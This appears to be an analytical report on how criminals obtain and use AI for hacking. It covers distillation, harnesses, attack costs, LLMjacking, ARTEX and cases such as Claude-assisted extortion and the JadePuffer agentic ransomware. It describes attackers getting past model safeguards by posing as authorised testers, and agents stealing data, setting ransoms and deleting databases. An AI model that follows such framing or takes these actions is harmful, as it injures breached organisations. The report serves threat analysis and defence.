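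The improvement shows up in exploit-writing. Anthropic researchers gave several models 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal test (quoted in Willison, 2026). GLM-5.3 took control of what the target program did next in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. If each model tried each task once, four successes and six are too close to rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. But a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks less than once in 50 such tests, so GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is probably real.

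GLM-5.3 still trails newer closed models. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves its answers. If the answer to a question *x* consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the simplest version of the method adjusts the student's parameters to make

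−Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

as small as possible. *P* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, so training makes the student more and more likely to write what the teacher wrote. This is cheap because the student doesn't have to find the solutions by trial and error. The most useful answers include the teacher's working, known as its reasoning trace, which is why US companies now hide or summarise those traces.

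Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to distill Google's Gemini models. Google saw no direct attacks on its models by state hacking groups. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Nothing in its account suggests that the campaign was meant to copy hacking skills.

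Seven months later, Anthropic described campaigns on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes distillation campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies, which reached its models through networks of fraudulent accounts. It gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
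| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume their campaigns ran for the full three months. Some of this traffic may not have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

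Most of the campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic says its distillation experiments produced significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can become more capable at hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about it. If so, blocking hacking questions to a public model won't fully prevent others from copying its hacking skills.

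Z.ai did target hacking skills directly. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and collected a closed model's solutions to them. They started with Anthropic's Fable but dropped it because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the top model of another US company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3's jump in exploit-writing therefore has at least three possible causes: better general training, practice on security tasks and copied solutions.

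A model trained on another model's outputs doesn't automatically inherit its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warned in February that models copied this way were unlikely to keep them. Fasano and colleagues later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. This result fits the warning, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, might have built weak safeguards regardless of any copying.

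Anthropic competes with these companies. It can count the requests on its own service, but it can't see how much those requests contributed to the resulting models.

### Can a copy beat the original?

A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* with results from ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios used flaws that he and his colleagues had found and never published, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One flaw let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, beat Opus 4.6, the model they were allegedly distilled from.

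The models may still have been distilled, since a student model can start from its teacher's solutions and then improve through practice, or learn from several teachers with different strengths. Lebovic argues only that distillation doesn't cap a model at its teacher's level. He also found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1, so the US companies were still ahead.

Safeguards may also have limited the teacher's performance. *Open weight models vs frontier models*, by the security company Hacktron, compared models on a codebase with 15 known flaws. DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 seven and Opus 4.8 only six. Hacktron isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that safeguards limited Opus 4.8. If this also happened to the teacher in Lebovic's test, the students may have outperformed it without being better at hacking.

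Kimi K3 may show that copying a frontier model's outputs does not always pass on its hacking ability. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain why the model was good in general but poor at exploits, since Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking answers out of the copied data. That explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had done little training on exploits.

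Distillation probably saves the Chinese developers time and money, since the campaigns would make little sense otherwise. But it can't fully explain their models' hacking skills. GLM-5.3 wrote exploits that Opus 4.6 could not, so it must have learned how from a stronger teacher or from its own practice.

### Better harnesses

Within two days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort had tested whether small, cheap models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, runs an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

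In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, explained its context and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results were mixed for a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One small open-weight model worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, while another declared the code secure.

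*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Fort had told the models which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, while Mythos Preview had to find the faulty function in an entire operating system. A model that sees only one function also has few chances to raise a false alarm, and false alarms were a serious weakness. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

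Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a problem across a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions would produce about 500 false alarms, and only one report in 51 would be real. A person or another part of the harness would have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

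Fort accepts that his test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit such flaws unaided. He argues that a good harness narrows the search and checks the results, so the model faces only the easier problem. He then built a simple scanner that ran cheap models over all the core code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that they found real bugs, including Anthropic's flagship example, without hand-picked snippets. This answers much of the objection, although Fort already knew about the flagship flaw when he built the scanner.

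Finding new flaws is better evidence, because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos describes using his own harness to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It worked with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo compared how the harness and the model affect bug-finding. He found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder material, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, even though it has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5. Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than the model's architecture, which fits what Z.ai later reported about GLM-5.3.

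Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives numbers for one kind of flaw, a missing check that lets one user of a website reach another user's data. It scores models by F1, which combines precision *p*, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall *r*, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

*F1* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

Given only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 32%. Semgrep's purpose-built harness scored 53 to 61%. The harness added at least 14 points, twice the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Code. Semgrep sells that harness, and the test covers only one type of flaw.

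With a good harness, even a model running on a laptop can be useful. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small Qwen model running entirely on a Mac produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on a finance app and a voting app, but only with the right harness. The two models' findings may not have been equally accurate or important.

The model still matters, however good the harness. When the security firm Vidoc ran two closed models in the same open-source harness, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. These tests mostly concern finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Fort himself thinks Mythos Preview stood apart at writing exploits. None of the models he tested reproduced its solution to the hardest part of the FreeBSD exploit. Several proposed alternatives, but he didn't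 test whether those worked.

Harnesses help hacking ability spread to criminals because they are ordinary software that people can copy and use with each new model. Someone with a working harness can therefore benefit from a better free model soon after its release. Anthropic says public harnesses now reproduce much of what a suspected state-sponsored group used for autonomous attacks in 2025.

### The price of a successful attack

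Open-weight models are also usually cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the actual computing cost may differ.

A cheap attempt isn't worth much if it fails. If every attempt costs *c* and has the same chance *p* of success, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, so the average cost per success is

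*c* / *p*.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the average cost per success may be much higher than the cost of a single attempt. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42, according to Martin. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives its success rates as three in ten on the Doing Life range and one in ten on its harder version. If the $42 covers only the attempt that succeeded, and failed attempts cost the same, the average cost per success would be $42 / 0.3 = $140 on the first and $42 / 0.1 = $420 on the second. Even the $140 is very uncertain, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 7% to 65%, which would mean a cost of about $600 at the low rate and $65 at the high one. AISI gave no comparable price for Mythos 5, so it isn't clear which model is cheaper per success.

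Open models are cheaper for work they can already do reliably. AISI found this on narrow tasks that both models in each comparison solved every time, so failures didn't distort the costs. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much.

On harder tasks, a very cheap model can fail often and still cost less per success. One range attempt with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro. If Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time, V4-Pro would need only one success in about 140 attempts to be cheaper. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing however many times it tries, and in a real attack each failure could alert the target.

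Spending more on each attempt brings diminishing returns. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a $10 attempt succeeds 10% of the time and each doubling adds five points, a $20 attempt would succeed 15% of the time and a $40 attempt 20%. The cost per success would rise from $100 to $133 and then $200.

Prices for exploits have also fallen within reach of ordinary criminals. GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary, attributes that figure to Anthropic. The figure covers one success, so it doesn't show the average cost per success. But a ransomware gang could easily afford an exploit at twenty times that price.

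### What restricting one model can affect

Restricting a single frontier model mainly affects distillation, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Safeguards on a public model can also help, as Z.ai's failure with Fable shows, but Z.ai then chose other models whose safeguards it judged weaker. Unless rival companies protect their models equally well, one company's restrictions mostly change which model gets copied.

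Restricting access to a frontier model leaves the other routes open. Developers will keep improving their models at programming because customers pay for it, and they can build security exercises from public records of flaws. A harness works with whatever model its user can get, and competition between providers keeps prices down. A restriction may still delay the followers, since they can't train on the best model's outputs. In Z.ai's case the delay can't have been very long, because within a little over four months GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, apparently without Z.ai ever having had access to it.

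## Where do criminals get the AI they use?

Most criminals who use AI probably use the same commercial models as everyone else, through ordinary accounts or through resold or stolen access. Others use open-weight models, which they rent from a hosting company or run on machines they control. Underground sellers also offer what they describe as custom AI for criminals. Since the summer of 2026, attackers have been connecting models to ARTEX, a free program written for security testers.

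Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that Google's researchers now assume all attackers use AI in some way. No reliable figures show how much of that AI comes from each source. Researchers count what they can observe, such as forum posts, attacks on decoy servers and control panels that attackers leave exposed, and careful criminals leave fewer of these traces.

### Criminal chatbots

Underground sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. They promised models without restrictions, but many were reselling access to ordinary ones under a new name, which takes far less money and expertise than training a capable model.

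Much of the AI sold to criminals still runs on commercial models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals struggle to develop their own models. Its main example was Xanthorox, a toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for attacks. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts behind it.

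Some services lack even the features they advertise. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an unrestricted AI. The advertised scanner and virus generator did not exist, and the service mostly summarised public articles about security. It had more than 4,000 registered users, but only about 200 had paid.

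One leak isn't enough to tell how common such frauds are, and some sellers do provide a working product. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service that could generate malware.

By mid-2026 the market had widened. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* lists frontier models with their safeguards already bypassed, supposedly homegrown models and AI-powered hacking services. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* describes research by the security company ThreatDown, which found sellers operating openly on the web with sites like those of ordinary software companies. Several repackaged mainstream models and ran their business on commercial cloud services, possibly without the providers' knowledge.

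### Resold accounts

A criminal can open an account with an AI company, but the company may ban it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing supply of software and services that get around such bans. Some register accounts in bulk and use up their free trials. Others pool many accounts behind a single connection, so that several customers can share them. The AI company still receives every request, but it can't easily tell which ones come from the same person.

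Google writes that both criminal and state-backed groups misuse commercial models. But the two groups it names as examples of bulk registration and pooling are linked to China, so the report is better evidence that these methods exist than that many criminals use them.

More direct evidence came in September, when John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that an underground economy was growing up around access to AI. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which relays the interview, sellers were offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some promised free replacement logins if the AI company banned the first account, so a ban would cost the seller some money but barely interrupt the customer's access.

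### Hijacked models

Much of this cheap access is stolen. Researchers call the unauthorised use of someone else's model "LLMjacking". Criminals get in through a stolen key (a code that lets a program use a paid account), a compromised cloud account or a private AI server that its owner left open to the internet.

The first documented attacks to steal AI access date from mid-2024, according to Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term "LLMjacking" for them. CyberInsider reports that requests in Sysdig's data had grown tenfold by July 2024, but that most of the prompts were for role-play rather than hacking. A rise in stolen access therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in AI-assisted crime.

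The thieves have since become better organised. Techzine reported that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar Security traced a campaign in which three linked operations found exposed models, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated that year. In *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Muncaster (2026) reports that some of the criminals in these cases specialise in getting into companies' systems, while others run "LLM Mixers", which combine stolen access from many victims and resell it. The criminals who break in do much the same job as the initial access brokers who supply ransomware gangs.

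A company doesn't have to use AI to become a victim. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the company had never activated, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Some victims ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. One reseller charged its customers a flat monthly fee and left a single company with almost $1 million in costs.

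In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to run attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains how Symantec found it using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The model was to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was allowed to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

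The hijacked model would do the planning as well as answer questions, and its owner would pay for the computing. The agent was also supposed to collect keys from the systems it broke into, so one hijacked model could have given the operators access to others. But the decoy never carried out the instructions, and Symantec's evidence doesn't show whether the agent works.

Searches for exposed models are common. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed configuration files.

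### Software made for security testers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX is a ready-made hacking harness that automates much of this work, and its developer released it for free in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents plans and carries out the steps.

The developer said ARTEX was for authorised tests only, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were using it by August, about a month after its release. That month covers only the first attackers, and routine use takes longer. It still suggests that the adoption lag can be short when somebody else has already built the harness.

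After reports of abuse, the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October. This had little effect because copies and modified versions were already circulating. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published four weeks later, counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the software, including 1,608 that were running and publicly reachable. Some of these systems may belong to lawful testers, but the FBI expects the true total to be much higher because researchers can't see installations behind firewalls.

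Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats ARTEX as one of several such frameworks that attackers now use. Criminals and hired testers need nearly the same features, so developers can't easily remove the criminal uses and keep the lawful ones. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that these frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. They presumably also reduce the skill a small company needs to check its own defences, so withdrawing one may deprive such companies of a useful tool while criminals keep using their copies.

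ARTEX doesn't include a model, so its users have to get one elsewhere. Some attackers have run similar software on hijacked models. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy AI servers to power hacking tools, two of which were penetration-testing frameworks.

### Why many criminals still prefer Claude and ChatGPT

In July 2026, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models require considerable technical expertise and computing power. His view is consistent with a count by the security company CrowdStrike, cited in Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, in which criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. However, people also say "ChatGPT" when they mean AI in general,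 and they may discuss a model without using it.

Commercial services are convenient because criminals can use them in a browser, with nothing to install or maintain. The best closed models are also better than anything available to download. And many of the things criminals want, such as a translation or help with a broken program, look harmless, so safeguards are unlikely to block them.

Running a strong open model is much harder, mainly because of its size. A model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, needs at least

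*N* × *b* / 8

bytes of memory. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Transmit Security, so it needs about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to 4 bits, usually at some cost in quality, brings this down to 377 gigabytes. That would still take five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing any memory for the text the model is working on. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, needs only about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can provide.

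The release lag of four to seven months is therefore based partly on models that few criminals could run at home. A criminal using a laptop is limited to weaker models, for which the lag is longer.

Many people run models privately. ThreatDown found 6,644 downloadable models whose publishers described them as "uncensored" or similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. As SecurityBuzz points out, the count doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or what they wanted them for.

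Hultquist told the Financial Times that some criminal and state-backed groups also break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. They avoid paying for processors, but breaking in takes more skill than opening an account, and the victim may notice.

In the FBI's evidence from November, Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes their popularity to their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

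Walton and the FBI may both be right, because they describe different kinds of use. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day hardly notices the price of each answer. An ARTEX user may have agents working on many targets at once, so DeepSeek's much lower prices matter more. The FBI's sample may also be unusual, since investigators are more likely to see careless attackers' installations.

DeepSeek was popular with these attackers, but most of them probably paid for a hosted service rather than running the model themselves. ARTEX connects to outside AI providers, and even the Flash version of DeepSeek V4 has 285 billion parameters, which is too many for an ordinary computer. Although the model is open-weight, a company hosting it could still have seen their requests.

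Several developments could move more criminals to open models. Small models may become good enough for common crimes. Software like ARTEX already does some of the work of connecting a model to hacking tools. If Anthropic and OpenAI got better at catching abuse, more criminals might also decide that an open model was worth the inconvenience. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that both frontier and open-weight models have become useful enough to take over engineering work, and that falling running costs are changing the economics for attackers and defenders.

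Criminals who can get stolen access to closed models cheaply have little financial reason to switch to open ones. At the largest discount Google found, the long attempt that AISI priced at $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost about $2.55, not far above the $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro at full price, though typical discounts may be much smaller. Better protection of companies' keys and cloud accounts could therefore push some criminals towards open models.

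Transmit Security expects criminals to keep using a mix of models, with commercial services the most popular, small open models used for private work, and the largest open models run mainly through hosting companies. The company based this forecast on the models' abilities and hardware needs, and has not observed criminals using each of them.

### What providers and police can see

The source of a criminal's AI affects how easily anyone can notice the misuse and stop it:

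| Source | Who can see the requests | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The AI company, which also has account and payment details | Ban the account |
| Resold or pooled accounts | The AI company, though it may not know who is asking | Ban the accounts and shut down the seller |
| Stolen key or cloud account | The AI or cloud company, under the victim's name | Cancel the key or cap the victim's spending |
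| Exposed private AI server | The server's owner, if the server keeps logs | Secure the server |
| Underground service | The seller, and usually the AI company if the seller relies on one | Ban the seller's accounts or seize the service |
| Open-weight model at a hosting company | Possibly the hosting company | Close the customer's account |
| Open-weight model on the criminal's own machine | Only the criminal | Seize the machine |

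Ordinary accounts give investigators the most evidence. The AI company has the conversations, and the police can ask for them along with the name and payment details the customer gave. If the account was stolen, those records lead to the victim instead. Markovic notes that attackers who use hijacked models stay anonymous and avoid being banned or billed. But the victim has a strong reason to investigate an unexpected $100,000 charge, and cancelling one key can cut off everyone who bought access through it.

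Underground services also have a weakness that private models lack, because many customers depend on one seller. When Google disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox, every customer lost part of the service they were paying for. A seller's records can also help investigators. Positive Technologies could count the paying customers of the "hacker AI" after its code leaked, and police who seized such a service might be able to identify some of its customers.

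Hosted open models are harder to assess. The hosting company can close an account, but it may not monitor what its customers do, and a company in another country may be slow to help the police. If one host adopts a stricter policy, the customer may just move to a competitor, since many companies can offer the same open-weight model.

Even when a criminal runs a model privately, the attack is still visible. Security software on the victim's network may detect the break-in, and a ransomware gang still has to contact the victim and collect the money.

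## What have criminals been shown to do with AI?

Criminals have used AI to break into companies and government agencies, choose what to steal, write ransom demands and build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In at least one case, an AI agent ran most of a ransomware attack. Almost all the documented break-ins relied on stolen passwords or known flaws. Where investigators could identify the model, it was usually a closed one that anyone could pay to use.

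### Extortion and mass break-ins

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and demand money from the owners. The attacker hit 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious groups and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025).

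Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped an attacker move through the victims' networks. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) recounts that Claude also made decisions a criminal would normally make, choosing which data to take, setting ransom amounts after studying the victims' finances, and writing the notes that appeared on their screens. The human set the goal, supplied access details for at least one network and told Claude to work without asking for confirmation. Claude's role is well established because Anthropic had the attacker's conversations with it. Anthropic did not name the attacker, and the ransom sums are demands rather than payments.

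In three other cases, one person or a small group also attacked many organisations. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) treats this as a crime for money. It reports that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, based on records that researchers recovered from the attacker's servers. That is about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt, so the AI did most of the typing while the human directed it throughout. The operator used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, according to daily.dev's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), a summary of the same research.

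Also in February, Amazon reported that Russian-speaking hackers had broken into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries in five weeks. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) notes that they may have been just one person. The hackers used commercial AI services to find firewalls with simple passwords or no second login step. Amazon thought the campaign would have needed a larger and more skilled team without AI.

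The third case is the Bissa scanner operation, which collected passwords and keys on a large scale with help from Claude Code. Researchers analysed one of its servers, which had been active since at least September 2025 and which the operator had left exposed. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* gives the total as more than 900 organisations in one place and more than 900 successful exploits in another. The exploit count is safer to use, because one organisation can account for several exploits.

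### An exploit for an unknown flaw

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser, and let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Several prominent criminals were working together and planned to use it against many targets at once.

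The exploit required a valid username and password. This limited its use but was not prohibitive, because infostealers supply those in bulk. Google found the exploit before the mass attack began, told the software's maker about the flaw, and believes it may have prevented the attack.

Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code. The script contained long, tutorial-style comments, neat textbook-style formatting, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It doesn't think the model was Gemini, but it hasn't identified which model it was.

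The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw. A skilled person could have spotted the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, which would have left the same comments and invented score. However, models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The programmer had added an exception based on misplaced trust, which caused no crash and nothing that ordinary scanners would detect. A model can read the code, work out what the programmer intended and identify that the exception contradicts it.

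For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about whether criminals can do what Mythos Preview did to Firefox. Turning a memory error in a browser into control of the machine is hard even after someone has found the error. In this case, noticing the exception was probably most of the work.

### An amateur with two coding agents

The lone attacker from Uren's column left the most detailed record of any of these criminals. He was attacking other targets from a server he had taken over. The server's owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to OALABS, a security research group, which published its findings in June 2026 as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

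The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. Summaries differ on how much each model contributed. OALABS identifies the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Claude did most of the work, while Codex helped with research, checked reports and examined some of the hacked machines. Uren gives the exact versions as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both of which are closed models.

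Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often typed only a few vague words, with spelling mistakes. Claude then researched the target's exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it worked and collected passwords. The attacker easily got past the agents' safeguards, mostly by presenting the work as an authorised security test.

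He was much worse at making money. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, and OALABS found no proof that he earned anything. The CV he had asked Claude to edit contained his full name and location, so the attribution to both him and the AI is unusually firm, but only because he made a mistake that few professionals would.

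### Ransomware run by an agent

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig announced what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. It named the attacker JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how an agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and keys, and used that server to attack a second one that held a company's production database. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the second server, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

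Clark's best evidence that an agent carried out the attack is how the attacker handled failure. It created an administrator account, tried to log in and was refused. It issued a correct fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person could have read the error, found the cause and written the new code. It made similar corrections throughout the attack, each fitted to the particular failure. Its code was also full of comments explaining why it had chosen each target, and it reacted to ordinary written text that a simple scanner would have ignored.

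But the attack failed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the code, the agent had copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy. The payment address in the note appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation as an example. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so Sysdig can't tell whether the model reproduced it from its training data or the operator chose it.

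Aaron Walton of Expel objects in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that many reports left out the person who had directed the model. He thinks that person was probably unskilled, since an experienced criminal would have made sure of the keys and the payment. He also says the attacker provided no bitcoin address of their own. Sysdig found an address in the ransom note, but it may well belong to a stranger.

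The agent also may not have done everything itself. It logged in to the production database with the administrator's password, and Sysdig doesn't know where that password came from. If the operator supplied it, the agent didn't have to find its own way in. The first server may have been a decoy rather than a real victim, because Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured the agent's files. Axios also reported that the AI negotiated with the victim, but Clark's account contains only a ransom note with a contact address.

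ZeroFox, another security company, judged that code written by such agents was still unreliable and likely to result in broken extortion demands. It expected the next case to come from an unknown or minor group, not one of the ten biggest ransomware operations. That seems sensible, because an established gang needs victims to believe that paying will get their data back. Sysdig has since linked JadePuffer to ransomware built to destroy AI models.

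### Seventy-two hours in a company's cloud

A week after the JadePuffer report, the Israeli security firm Sygnia described a lone attacker who had compromised a large company's systems on Amazon's cloud service in about 72 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that the attacker wanted to extort the company and used only well-known techniques, with no new malware or zero-days. Sygnia estimates that the same job would normally take one person several weeks.

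Much of the speed came from working in parallel. At one point the attacker used four access keys from four separate accounts at once, according to Forkast. A person can do this too, but has to keep track of what each account can access and what they have already tried.

Sygnia inferred the use of AI from what the attacker left behind. Elektrine's *Sygnia* lists scripts, neatly structured reports and a lot of simultaneous activity. None of these is conclusive, since ordinary automation also works in parallel and people also write structured reports. Which AI model the attacker used is unknown. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the attacker successfully extorted the victim, but ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt.

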